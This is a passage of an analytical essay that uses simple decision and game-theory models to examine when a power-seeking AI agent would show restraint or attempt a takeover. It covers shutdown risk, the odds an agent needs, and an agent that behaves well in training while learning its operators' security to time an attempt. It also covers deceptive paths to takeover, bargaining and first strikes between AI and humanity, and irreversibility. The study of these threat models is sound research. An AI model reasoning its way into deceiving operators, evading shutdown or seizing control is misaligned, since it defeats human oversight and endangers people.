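The top of the fraction is what the agent gains today by grabbing, and the bottom is how far its income falls afterwards. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the break-even discount factor is 4/8 = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 values moderation at 60 and the grab at 28, so it holds back. An agent with δ = 0.3 values them at about 8.6 and 10.9, so it grabs.

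Thompson also works through three other cases:

- **Credible sanctions.** If people can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than putting up with it, the agent expects punishment and trades instead. It makes this choice once, so its discount factor has no effect.
- **Human exit.** If people can move their production to a rival superintelligence that takes less, the local one has a reason to take only a moderate share. The condition is the same as before, with s now standing for the income it has left after people flee.
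- **Trade on credit.** Suppose the agent has only one chance to take anything. People who expect theft will produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. The agent can then pay in advance for zinc that people will deliver later. It does this if its discount factor is at least I/E, where E is what the trade is worth on delivery and I is what it could earn by ignoring people altogether. With I = 3 and E = 6, this is again 0.5.

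He concludes that the worst outcome for people occurs only if they can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. He thinks impatience is unlikely, because a digital mind that can be backed up has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

However, an agent's lifespan doesn't determine its discount factor. A machine that could run for a million years might care mostly about the next hour, if that is what its training rewarded. Even those who assume that a superintelligence would be patient reach very different conclusions about what it would do. Thompson expects it to tax people indefinitely. Saklakov expects an almost immortal AI to take over at the slightest opportunity. Yampolskiy thought it could wait for decades and then strike.

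Thompson's result also depends on s being lower than T. Suppose the agent could replace people with its own machines after grabbing everything, and get 7 per step instead of 2. Grabbing everything would then yield more immediately and at every later step, so even a very patient agent would have no reason to hold back. Thompson's answer is that people would still have a comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than people at making zinc, its computing power may be more valuable elsewhere, such as in interstellar engineering, so the agent would do better to leave the zinc to people. This is a good reason to expect some gains from keeping people at work. But people also use land and energy, and if the agent has more valuable uses for those too, s could still exceed T.

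Restraint in this model doesn't count against the claim that agents seek power, because the agent already has power and is declining a further gain in resources. Its restraint isn't kind either, since the people it taxes receive nothing in return, and Thompson says the same logic would apply if it enslaved them.

### Which action brings the permanent loss

The more patient an agent is, the more it cares about lasting losses. A patient agent doesn't hold back in Saklakov's model, because it may be shut down for good while it waits, but it does in Thompson's, because production never recovers from grabbing. The same discount factor can therefore lead to opposite behaviour.

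The table compares three agents. It uses a 1% shutdown risk and a free takeover for Saklakov's model, and the numbers 10, 6 and 2 for Thompson's.

| Discount factor | Restraint and takeover in Saklakov's model | Choice | Moderation and grab in Thompson's model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.42 and 0.43 | holds back | 8.57 and 10.86 | grabs |
| 0.7 | 3.26 and 2.33 | holds back | 20.00 and 14.67 | holds back |
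| 0.95 | 16.81 and 19.00 | takes over | 120.00 and 48.00 | holds back |

We can check this explanation by making the losses temporary. Suppose shutdown in Saklakov's model lasts for only one step, after which people switch the agent back on. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, restraint is now worth 99.02, up from 50.25, while a takeover with no penalty is still worth 99. When shutdown was permanent, the agent would have accepted a penalty of up to 48.75 to take control, but now it narrowly prefers restraint even when there is no penalty.

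Suppose production in Thompson's model recovers after a single lean step. An agent that grabs everything whenever it can then alternates between earning 10 and 2. That averages 6, the same as moderation, but the larger amounts come first, so the agent prefers grabbing at every discount factor below 1. When the damage lasts longer, agents need less patience to hold back. They do so at discount factors above about 0.62 if recovery takes two lean steps, and above 0.5 if production never recovers.

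An agent could easily face both kinds of loss. Suppose it can take a moderate share worth 6 at every step, with a 10% chance each time that people shut it down for good. Or it can grab everything for 10, which ends the risk of shutdown but cuts its payoff to 2 per step from then on. Neither paper considers this case, but their formulas combine easily. Moderation is worth 6/(1 − 0.9δ), and the grab is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal when the discount factor δ is about 0.60 or 0.93.

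| Discount factor | Moderation | Grab | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.22 | 10.86 | grabs |
| 0.7 | 16.22 | 14.67 | holds back |
| 0.9 | 31.58 | 28.00 | holds back |
| 0.95 | 41.38 | 48.00 | grabs |

The least patient agent grabs because it hardly cares about the fall in its income. The most patient one grabs because a small permanent income is worth more to it than a larger one that will probably end within a few dozen steps. Agents in between hold back. Making an agent in this situation more patient may therefore cause it to start or stop holding back, depending on how patient it was before.

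A longer horizon therefore explains neither restraint nor takeover unless we also know what each action puts at risk and for how long. Defenders of instrumental convergence need to specify these details as well as a discount factor to make a prediction.

Whether an agent holds back also depends on what triggers a shutdown. Saklakov's agent faces the same risk p at every step however well it behaves, whereas the people in Thompson's first case punish only theft. If people only shut down agents that try to take over, an agent that holds back has p = 0. Restraint is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 1 + C more than the value of takeover at any discount factor, so in this model even a very patient agent gains nothing by taking over.

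### A known last step and a random one

Both models so far give the agent an endless future. But many tasks end, and an agent that knows when its task will end may behave differently from one that doesn't. Backward induction is the usual way to work out what such an agent will do. It finds the best choice at the last step, uses that to find the best choice at the step before, and continues back to the first. In Thorstad's account of Thornley's theorem, backward induction is the assumption that an agent predicts its choices at the next step and takes them into account when it chooses now.

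Suppose the chess machine knows which game will be its last and values every game up to then equally (γ = 1), which isolates the effect of the deadline. The shutdown risk is 10% per game, and an attempt on the switch takes one game and always works. In the last game an attempt is useless because there are no later games to protect. With two games left, an attempt gives up one game to secure the other, so it is worth 1, while playing on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The table continues from there and assumes that a machine that plays now will make the best choices available to it later.

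| Games left, including this one | Value of playing now | Value of trying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | plays |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1 | plays |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2 | plays |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3 | plays |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4 | plays |
| 6 | 4.69 | 5 | tries |
| 7 | 5.50 | 6 | tries |

With six or more games left, the machine goes for the switch immediately. If its first opportunity comes with five games left, it lets the opportunity pass and plays to the end, so this machine becomes safer as the deadline approaches.

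A deadline has the opposite effect on Thompson's superintelligence. At the last step it has no future income to protect, so it grabs everything and gets 10 instead of 6. At any earlier step it can grab now, or take a moderate share and grab at the next step. Grabbing now makes the next step lean, so the two steps are worth 10 + 2δ, compared with 6 + 10δ for waiting. Later income is the same either way, so the break-even discount factor is again 0.5. With δ = 0.9 and ten steps, the agent takes a moderate share nine times and grabs everything at the last.

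Here a restrained agent really is waiting, and the claim includes when it will stop. If the agent grabs at the fourth step, or is still moderate at the tenth, the specification was wrong.

The prediction changes again if people can foresee the grab. Suppose they produce only enough to live on whenever they expect to lose everything, so that the agent gets 2 at that step whatever it does. They will do this at the last step. The agent then has nothing to lose by grabbing at the ninth, because it will get 2 at the tenth either way. People can foresee that too, so they cut production at the ninth step, which gives the agent a reason to grab at the eighth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so people never produce a surplus. Over ten steps without discounting, the agent gets 20, when it could have had 64 if people had trusted it until the end.

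This becomes less believable as the run gets longer. In a run of a thousand steps, people would have to give up production today because of a chain of a thousand inferences about what a perfectly rational agent would do. Thorstad mentions that some authors reject backward induction as a principle for choices over time, though he doesn't pursue this objection himself. A prediction based on a known deadline should therefore state how far ahead each side reasons, and whether each expects the other to do the same.

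Suppose instead that nobody knows which step will be the last, and that after every step there is a 10% chance that the arrangement ends, whatever the agent has done. It still lasts ten steps on average, but the agent has no known last step to reason back from. The chance of ending works like additional discounting, so an agent with δ = 0.9 behaves as if its discount factor were 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because this is above 0.5, Thompson's agent takes a moderate share at every step until the arrangement ends. It would take everything at the first step only if the chance of ending were above about 44% per step.

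Saklakov uses the same arithmetic when he calls γ(1 − p) the agent's effective discount per step. But a risk of shutdown and a risk that everything ends are equivalent only for an agent that holds back, because takeover removes only the first. Suppose the chess machine has γ = 0.9 and its attempt on the switch is certain to work. With a 10% risk of shutdown after each game, the attempt is worth 9 and playing on is worth 5.26, so the machine makes the attempt, as before. If the 10% is instead the chance that the tournament closes for everyone, playing on is still worth 5.26 but the attempt is worth 4.26, so the machine leaves the switch alone.

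## How does the strength of the opposition decide whether and when an agent moves?

A takeover always succeeds in Saklakov's model, so the agent never has to consider whether people could stop it. We can add opposition by giving the attempt a probability of success, q, which is lower when the opposition is stronger. The calculations with q below are our extension of his model.

### The odds an agent needs

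Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent off for good, so it earns nothing afterwards, and it pays the takeover cost C whether or not the attempt works. Trying is then worth −C + qγ/(1 − γ), while restraint is still worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The agent is indifferent when

break-even q = [C + 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))] × (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk and a cost of 1, restraint is worth 50.25 and certain success would bring 99 before the cost. The agent therefore moves only if its chance of success is at least (50.25 + 1)/99, or about 0.52. At γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.09. The table gives the break-even chance of success for a cost of 1.

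| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk 1% | Shutdown risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none is high enough | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Agents accept worse odds if they are patient or if people are likely to switch them off anyway. The claim that an agent held back because the opposition was too strong can now be proved wrong. If the agent had a 30% chance of success and faced a 1% shutdown risk, the claim holds for γ = 0.99 but not for γ = 0.999.

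### How much depends on takeover being easy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover mostly leave out this calculation. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that they rely heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different paths, and such an AI can ignore the possibility of failure.

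In a later version, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power. Besides the success chance, he considers four attitudes of the AI:

- **Satisfaction** is how much it values the best plan without a power grab.
- **Ambition** is how much it values what it would have after succeeding.
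- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

In the extended model, satisfaction is the value of restraint, ambition is γ/(1 − γ), and inhibition is part of C. If C is 0 and failure is worth 0, the break-even success chance is satisfaction divided by ambition. An agent that would lose a further 50 by failing, perhaps because people would also undo its past work, needs a success chance of about 0.68 instead of 0.52.

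The same division explains Carlsmith's point about an AI that wants to make a single paperclip. In the classic story, the AI takes over the world to check that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure. Restraint is then worth 0.999 and a takeover is worth at most 1, so the takeover needs at least a 99.9% chance of success. Carlsmith notes that even a 1% risk of the AI being shut down and the paperclip destroyed would make the plan unappealing.

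The number of paths matters because an agent's inhibitions may rule out one path but not another. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk has a path to takeover with a 90% chance of success that involves deceiving its operators, and its dislike of deception makes C equal to 60. That path is worth 29.1 to the agent, well below the 50.25 it gets from restraint. If the agent also has an honest path with a 60% chance of success and C equal to 1, that path is worth 58.4, so the agent takes over. An observer who knew only about the deceptive path would have predicted restraint. A specification therefore needs a success chance and a value of C for every path the agent might consider, which is manageable for a few paths but not for thousands.

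Carlsmith also points out that an agent can only take over the world in ways that are possible. Someone might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want one they would have to destroy with nuclear weapons first. If the fighting would halve everything our agent earned afterwards, a takeover that was certain to work would be worth 49.5 before costs, and the agent would still prefer restraint.

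He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have an overwhelming advantage if AI improved very quickly. But he also expects many slightly weaker AIs to exist by then, some of which people could use to improve security and monitoring. If an agent faces that sort of opposition, we can't predict whether it will seek power just from knowing that power would be useful to it.

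### Gaining power lawfully

A commenter under Carlsmith's 2024 post argues that even an AI that could take over might be better off gaining power lawfully, because a war would destroy resources and give everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. If its goal were paperclips, it could sell its labour, save the proceeds, and buy an enormous number of them.

Another commenter objects that these are just ways of saying that takeover wouldn't be easy. The first commenter replies that takeover could be easy and still not worthwhile, because compromise could become more attractive as well. I think the first commenter is right, because attempting takeover has to be better for the agent than its best alternative, and being easy doesn't guarantee that.

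For example, suppose the agent could get legal protection that cut its shutdown risk from 1% to 0.1% per step without changing its goals or abilities. At γ = 0.99, restraint would then be worth 91 instead of 50.25. If attempting a takeover reduced the agent's total reward by 1, it would need a success chance of about 0.93 to try.

Lawful gains can still be harmful, though. The second commenter imagines AIs that persuade people to hand over control, or that find a legal way to build factories that boil the oceans. It is also unclear whether lawful gains should count as confirmation, since an agent that gets rich through trade gains power without a takeover. If a defender of instrumental convergence would count both trade and takeover, they have to say so beforehand, and the prediction then rules out much less.

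### Turning "it is biding its time" into a date

With a fixed success chance, the agent tries at once or not at all, but waiting can pay if it makes success more likely. Suppose the agent gradually learns how its operators' security works, so that its success chance at step t is

q(t) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^t.

It starts at 50%, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. To keep things simple, let C be 0.

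Trying at step t is worth q(t) × γ/(1 − γ). An agent that waits one more step earns a reward of 1 and, if nobody switches it off, tries with a better chance. It should therefore move at the first step when

q(t) × γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1 + γ(1 − p) × q(t + 1) × γ/(1 − γ).

The agent only needs to look one step ahead because the improvements from waiting keep shrinking. Once waiting one more step isn't worthwhile, waiting longer isn't either. The table applies the rule to an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk.

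| Step | Success chance | Value of trying now | Value of trying one step later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.50 | 54.37 | waits |
| 10 | 82.6% | 81.74 | 82.81 | waits |
| 17 | 91.7% | 90.74 | 90.75 | waits |
| 18 | 92.5% | 91.57 | 91.48 | tries |

This agent really is biding its time, and it stops at step 18. Different values give different dates:

| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk p | When it tries | Success chance then |
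|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | never | – |
| 0.95 | 1% | step 23 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 1% | step 18 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1% | step 17 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 5% | step 5 | 70% |

The agent with γ = 0.9 never attempts a takeover. It prefers restraint even when a takeover is certain to work, so it isn't waiting for better odds, even if it holds back for a thousand steps.

Among the agents that do try, the more patient ones try slightly earlier. One benefit of waiting is the reward the agent collects in the meantime, and a single reward matters less to an agent that expects a long future. If a defender predicted an attempt at step 18 and nothing happened, they couldn't explain the failure by saying that the agent must have a longer horizon than they thought, because a longer horizon makes the attempt come earlier here.

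A fair prediction would give a range of steps rather than step 18 exactly. If the agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk committed at the start to trying at any one step from 12 to 25, it would lose less than 2% of the value of the best plan, so a real agent that planned slightly imperfectly could easily choose another step in that range. The prediction would also have to allow for the one in six such agents that people switch off before step 18. An attempt at step 2, or continued restraint at step 60, would still be evidence against the prediction.

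The prediction also depends on how q grows. If the operators improve their security as fast as the agent learns, the success chance stays at 50%. With C = 0 the agent needs about 51%, so it never tries.

### Reasons to move early

The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers an AI that has a goal meaningless to people and behaves well in training while it waits for a chance to take over. Waiting is risky for this AI even if nobody suspects it, because further training might replace its goal. Its developers might also abandon the model for a better one, or because the company's board fires the chief executive.

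Judged by the AI's present goal, losing that goal is much like being shut down permanently. The post suggests that the AI would weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chances to find the best time to wait before acting. The rule above does this if p includes the risk of losing the goal. Suppose that at each step the risk of shutdown is 1% and the risk that retraining replaces the goal is 4%. The total is about 5%, so an agent with γ = 0.99 tries at step 5 instead of step 18, with a 30% chance of failure instead of 8%. This supports the post's main conclusion that the first takeover attempt may be weaker and easier to defeat than people expect.

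If the extra risk is a risk of shutdown, raising it from 1% to 5% makes an agent less likely to take over, so the danger of provoking models is not by itself a reason for developers to leave them alone. At 1%, about 83% of such agents reach step 18 and 92% of those succeed, so 77% take over. At 5%, about 77% reach step 5 and 70% of those succeed, so 55% take over. This benefit could disappear if retraining only replaces one alien goal with another, since the new agent may inherit everything the old one had learned about the operators' security.

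Whether retraining makes an AI hurry depends on how much of its goal would survive. The post considers whether an AI could protect its goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. The AI might not manage this before it was able to attempt a takeover. Its goal might also survive training largely intact without such manipulation. A 4% chance that retraining would destroy a quarter of what the AI valued would be roughly as bad for it as a 1% chance of losing everything.

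A commenter under the post doubts that the first AI capable of takeover would be so rational about timing, and expects some systems to break out too early and others to wait too long. Another replies that any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity would probably be fairly rational. If the first commenter is right, we should predict that attempts by many systems would be spread over a range of dates, and we could learn little from a single early attempt.

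### People who see the attempt coming

In the cases so far, the operators have not reacted to what they expect the agent to do. But if an observer can calculate that the agent will move at step 18, the operators can too, and they have a reason to act first.

By announcing a shutdown date, the operators make the agent act sooner than it otherwise would. Suppose they announce that they will switch it off at the end of step 9. At that step, an attempt is worth 79.8 to the agent and one last step of work is worth 1, so it tries, with an 81% chance of success. If the operators foresee this and bring the shutdown forward to step 8, the agent tries at step 8. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first, where an attempt is worth 49.5 and restraint is again worth 1.

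Both sides might do better to reach an agreement. The most influential study of why states sometimes fail to do this is Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because war destroys lives and resources, there should be a deal that both states prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they can still fail to agree if they have private information about their strength, or if one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal.

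Suppose an AI and humanity divide a flow of resources worth 1 per step. If they fight, the war permanently destroys a fifth of the flow and the winner gets the rest. With a 50% chance of winning, each side expects 0.4 per step from war. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning will jump to 90% at the next step. It could then get 0.72 per step by fighting, so people could keep at most 0.28. At γ = 0.99, fighting now is worth 40 to them, while peace is worth at most 28.7, even if the AI gives them everything in the first step. People therefore attack while they still have an even chance. The AI would promise them a larger share to prevent this, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong. As Fearon says of declining states, people attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, not because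 they expect the AI to attack them.

If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 60%, people could keep up to 0.52 per step and peace could be worth 52.5 to them, so they would have no need to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for bargaining to break down. When both sides are very patient, they fight if

(rise in the stronger side's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d,

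where d is the share of the resources that war destroys. With d = 0.2, the chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points in one step.

The speed of the change therefore matters as well as its size. In the example where the agent studied its operators' security, its chance rose by a total of almost 50 points, but by no more than 5 points in any one step. The example therefore never meets Powell's condition with d = 0.2, although the same total rise in a single step would.

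### Who makes the offers

Fearon's own condition is much easier to meet. In his version the state whose power is growing makes all the demands, and war has a fixed cost c for the other state. With q₁ and q₂ for the growing state's chance of winning before and after the change, the other state attacks if

γq₂ − q₁ > c(1 − γ)².

With the rise from 50% to 60% and c = 10, war is again worth 40 to people at γ = 0.99, but peace is now worth at most 30.7, so they attack. In Powell's version, people make the offers and keep whatever is saved by not fighting, whereas in Fearon's, the AI makes the demands and leaves people no more than they could get by fighting. Predicting when people will try to shut down a growing AI therefore requires knowing who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

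Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit or give away its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. Similarly, an AI might turn down more computing power because accepting it would alarm people. This kind of restraint differs from waiting, because the agent may never take the power it declined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar strategy for the United States, which could try to show its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

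An AI's promise about how it will act once it is stronger only works if the other side believes it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools that would make AIs' commitments verifiable among the tools that AIs might develop. If people could check that an AI would keep its promise, they would have less reason to attack it first.

The advantage of striking first can also rule out peace. Suppose each side wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if the other does, and war destroys a tenth of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.54 of the original resources per step by attacking first. No peaceful split gives both sides that much, because their shares would add up to 1.08. If war destroys a fifth, each can expect only 0.48 by attacking first, so both do better with an even split. A specification therefore has to state how an agent's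 chance of success depends on who moves first.

These results are about perfectly informed, rational states, and Fearon is cautious about how often they explain real wars by themselves. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power before 1914, but he doubts that this alone produced the war. He thinks such pressures more often raise the risk of war in combination with other causes.

### AI and humanity as opponents

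*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the bargaining model to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. It excludes much stronger AIs because the gap in power would be too large for a strategic model to be useful, as it is between people and the ants they step on.

Goldstein expects power shifts to be a particular problem because more data and computing power can produce sudden new abilities, and AIs may be able to improve themselves. Powell's condition supports Goldstein's concern about sudden jumps and suggests why his proposal to cap increases in capability could help. Capping the increase at each step might prevent war even if the AI eventually became just as strong.

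Goldstein also thinks AIs and humans would often disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse information differently. Fearon describes such a disagreement before the war of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. If an AI and humanity each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.56 per step from fighting, and no split can give both that much.

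A specification should therefore include two values of q, the agent's estimate and its opponents'. The true chance only determines who wins, whereas the agent's estimate determines whether it tries to take over and its opponents' estimate helps determine whether they act first.

### When is peace an equilibrium?

Saklakov also models people's response, using a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. He claims that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if takeover is worth at least as much to the AI as restraint, but that peace can be an equilibrium if takeover is worth less.

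The condition depends on the whole comparison, not just the cost C, since a very impatient agent prefers restraint even when C is 0. Saklakov's informal argument also assumes that both sides are rational and that each knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows its own, and so on.

The claim is too strong when the AI is exactly indifferent between fighting and cooperating. It gains nothing by switching to fighting, so trust and cooperation do form a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov expects people to strike anyway in case the AI chooses to fight. That fear is reasonable, but it relies on an added assumption about how the AI breaks ties.

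More seriously, Saklakov keeps the advantage of takeover fixed whatever people do, although he acknowledges that an imminent shutdown would increase it. If trusting the AI means people will never switch it off unless it attacks, even a very patient AI gains nothing by taking over, so peace is an equilibrium. His conclusion holds if people keep switching AIs off at random while claiming to trust them, or if they can't commit to stopping these shutdowns.

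Distrust can also produce a conflict that neither side wants. With γ = 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk and a penalty of 1 for fighting, the AI needs a 52% chance of success before it will attack people who trust it. If it knows they are about to switch it off, it can lose only the penalty by fighting, so a chance of just over 1% is enough. At a 20% chance of success, the AI cooperates if it expects trust and fights if it expects an attack. People likewise prefer to trust an AI that will cooperate and to strike first against one that will fight. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria with the same horizon and the same strength of opposition.

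### The folk theorem

A game can have many more equilibria when the same players play it repeatedly. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, covers games that repeat without a known end. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

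Suppose that at each step people can share resources with an AI or withhold them, and the AI can keep to an agreed share or grab extra. The payoffs are as follows:

| | AI keeps to its share | AI grabs extra |
|---|---|---|
| People share | people 3, AI 3 | people 0, AI 5 |
| People withhold | people 5, AI 0 | people 1, AI 1 |

Let both sides have γ = 0.9, and suppose they agree that if either departs from an established pattern, people will withhold and the AI will grab at every later step. At least three patterns are then equilibria:

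- **The AI never grabs.** Each side gets 3 per step, worth 30 in total. Either could get 5 once by breaking the pattern, but would get only 1 per step afterwards, for a total of 14.
- **The AI grabs at every second step, and people go on sharing.** When the AI grabs, people get nothing at that step, but continuing is still worth 14.2 to them. Withholding would be worth only 10. At the other steps, continuing is worth 15.8 to people and breaking the pattern 14.
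- **The AI grabs and people withhold at every step.** Each side gets 1 per step, and neither can do better by changing on its own.

With the same goal, discount factor and opponents, the AI may therefore show restraint always, half the time, or never, depending on the equilibrium. Someone who chooses the equilibrium after watching the AI can explain any of the three. A specification for agents that interact repeatedly must also include the expected equilibrium. Powell similarly argues that, without a convincing theory of which equilibrium states will choose, the existence of a bad equilibrium explains little about why they fight.

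One way to predict the choice is to look for a focal point, an option that stands out to both sides and that each expects the other to respect. For example, states might agree to spare each other's cities. Goldstein worries that AIs and humans would lack such focal points, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. If he is right, even someone who knows how patient and strong both sides are will find it hard to predict which equilibrium they reach.

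The folk theorem doesn't apply when one player's move can leave the others unable to punish it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to live side by side, the prospect of future cooperation can't make them safe, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Similarly, a threat to withhold resources can deter an AI from grabbing a little extra at each step, but it gives much less protection against a takeover that leaves people unable to withhold anything.

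## What difference does it make whether a choice can be undone?

A gunslinger can't undo a shot, but if he waits he can still shoot tomorrow. The agents in the models so far have known what success would be worth to them. An agent that isn't sure it will want what it seizes has another reason to wait, because it may find out before it commits itself. Economists worked out the value of this kind of waiting in the 1970s, in work on forests and wilderness.

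### Canals, forests and information

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, consider how a government should decide whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. They argue that it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost recreation, by some margin. The canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, whereas a government that puts off building can still build later.

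The reasoning goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, whose example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which settles its use in both periods, or preserve it now and decide again in the second period. By then the planner will have learned what each use is worth. The two choices have these values:

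- preserving now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]
- developing now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods, and E is the average over everything the planner might learn. 0 stands for preserved land and 1 for developed land. A planner who preserves the land learns first and then picks the better use, so the maximum comes inside the average.

A careless planner averages the benefit of each use and then picks the higher average, which gives max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. This is never more than the correct figure and is often less. Fisher says that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake. The difference between the two figures is the quasi-option value of preserving the land, which is the value of being able to use the information when it comes. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it also applies to agents that maximise expected value.

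Henry predicted that people who expect more information will choose more flexible positions, and he called this the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, human subjects behaved as he predicted.

### A seizure that may prove a mistake

Suppose an AI system can seize the data centres it runs on. It would gain 12 but permanently lose people's willing cooperation, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or 20 to the system. The seizure is therefore worth either +10 or −8, and the system will learn which after one step, whatever it does. To isolate the effect of reversibility, assume that the seizure always succeeds, that nobody will shut the system down, and that never seizing is worth 0.

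Seizing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. If the system waits, it will seize only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 one step later, or 5γ. It therefore waits if γ is above 0.2.

Now suppose the system can undo a bad seizure by handing back control, which cuts its total loss from 8 to 1. Seizing now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Waiting is still worth 5γ, so the system waits only if γ is above 0.9.

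For any discount factor γ between 0.2 and 0.9, what the system does depends only on whether it can undo its choice. At γ = 0.5, for example, it goes ahead with a seizure if it can undo it, and holds back otherwise.

*The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* uses a single parameter to describe how reversible an investment is. We can do the same here with k, the total loss that remains after the system has recovered as much as it can from a bad seizure. Seizing now is then worth 5 − k/2, and the break-even discount factor is 1 − k/10.

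| Loss from a bad seizure (k) | Value of seizing now | The system waits if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | never |
| 1 | 4.5 | γ is above 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | γ is above 0.6 |
| 8 (it can't undo the seizure) | 1.0 | γ is above 0.2 |

The top row matches McDonald and Siegel's remark that waiting has no value if an investor can always recover the full cost.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule that explains the table: an investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. At γ = 0.5, delaying the irreversible seizure by one step loses 0.5, because a gain of 1 shrinks to 0.5. The information is worth 2, because it raises the value of acting at the next step from 0.5 to 2.5. If the system can undo a bad seizure at a loss of 1, delay loses 2.25 and the information is worth only 0.25,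 because the system could make the same discovery after seizing and correct its mistake at a small loss.

### How large a gain must be

Real agents often learn gradually rather than all at once. McDonald and Siegel model a project whose value V moves up and down at random, while the cost F of starting it is fixed and the opportunity never expires. The investor knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth later. The best rule is to wait until V reaches

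F × ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ.

Here α is the average yearly growth of V, σ² is the variance of that growth, and ρ is the discount rate. With α = 0, σ² = 0.02 and ρ = 0.02, the equation reduces to ε(ε − 1) = 2. This gives ε = 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. When V equals F, investing today would gain nothing, but the opportunity to invest is still worth 25 cents for each dollar of cost. According to the published version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), reasonable parameter values can lead to a threshold of twice the cost.

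This agent would hold back from a takeover that would bring it 1.5 times the value of what it gives up, though an observer who knew that ratio might predict a takeover. Greater uncertainty makes the agent hold back for longer. If the variance is four times as high, the threshold for acting rises from 2 to about 3.7 times the value of what it gives up.

McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as it might if a rival brought out a better product. An annual chance of such a loss has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount. With the original variance, a 4% chance lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5 times the cost, and a 10% chance lowers it to about 1.33. Permanent shutdown would be such a loss for an AI system. A system at risk of shutdown should therefore accept a smaller margin of value over cost before acting, just as the agent in the earlier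 timing model tried sooner when its shutdown risk rose.

Fisher argues that quasi-option value in environmental economics is equivalent to the value of postponement in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's investment theory. The two are not always exactly equal. In the irreversible seizure example, at γ = 0.9, the information is worth 3.6, but being able to postpone the seizure raises the system's expected value from 1 to 4.5, a gain of 3.5. The difference of 0.1 is what a system that expected no information would lose by waiting, so it would seize at once. The two values are equal only if the agent would wait even without the information.

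These results are about all-or-nothing choices. An agent that can take as much or as little as it likes is harder to predict. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to accept less at one time in exchange for more at another. So knowing that an agent can't undo its choice isn't enough to predict how much it will take.

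### When keeping options open means leaving power alone

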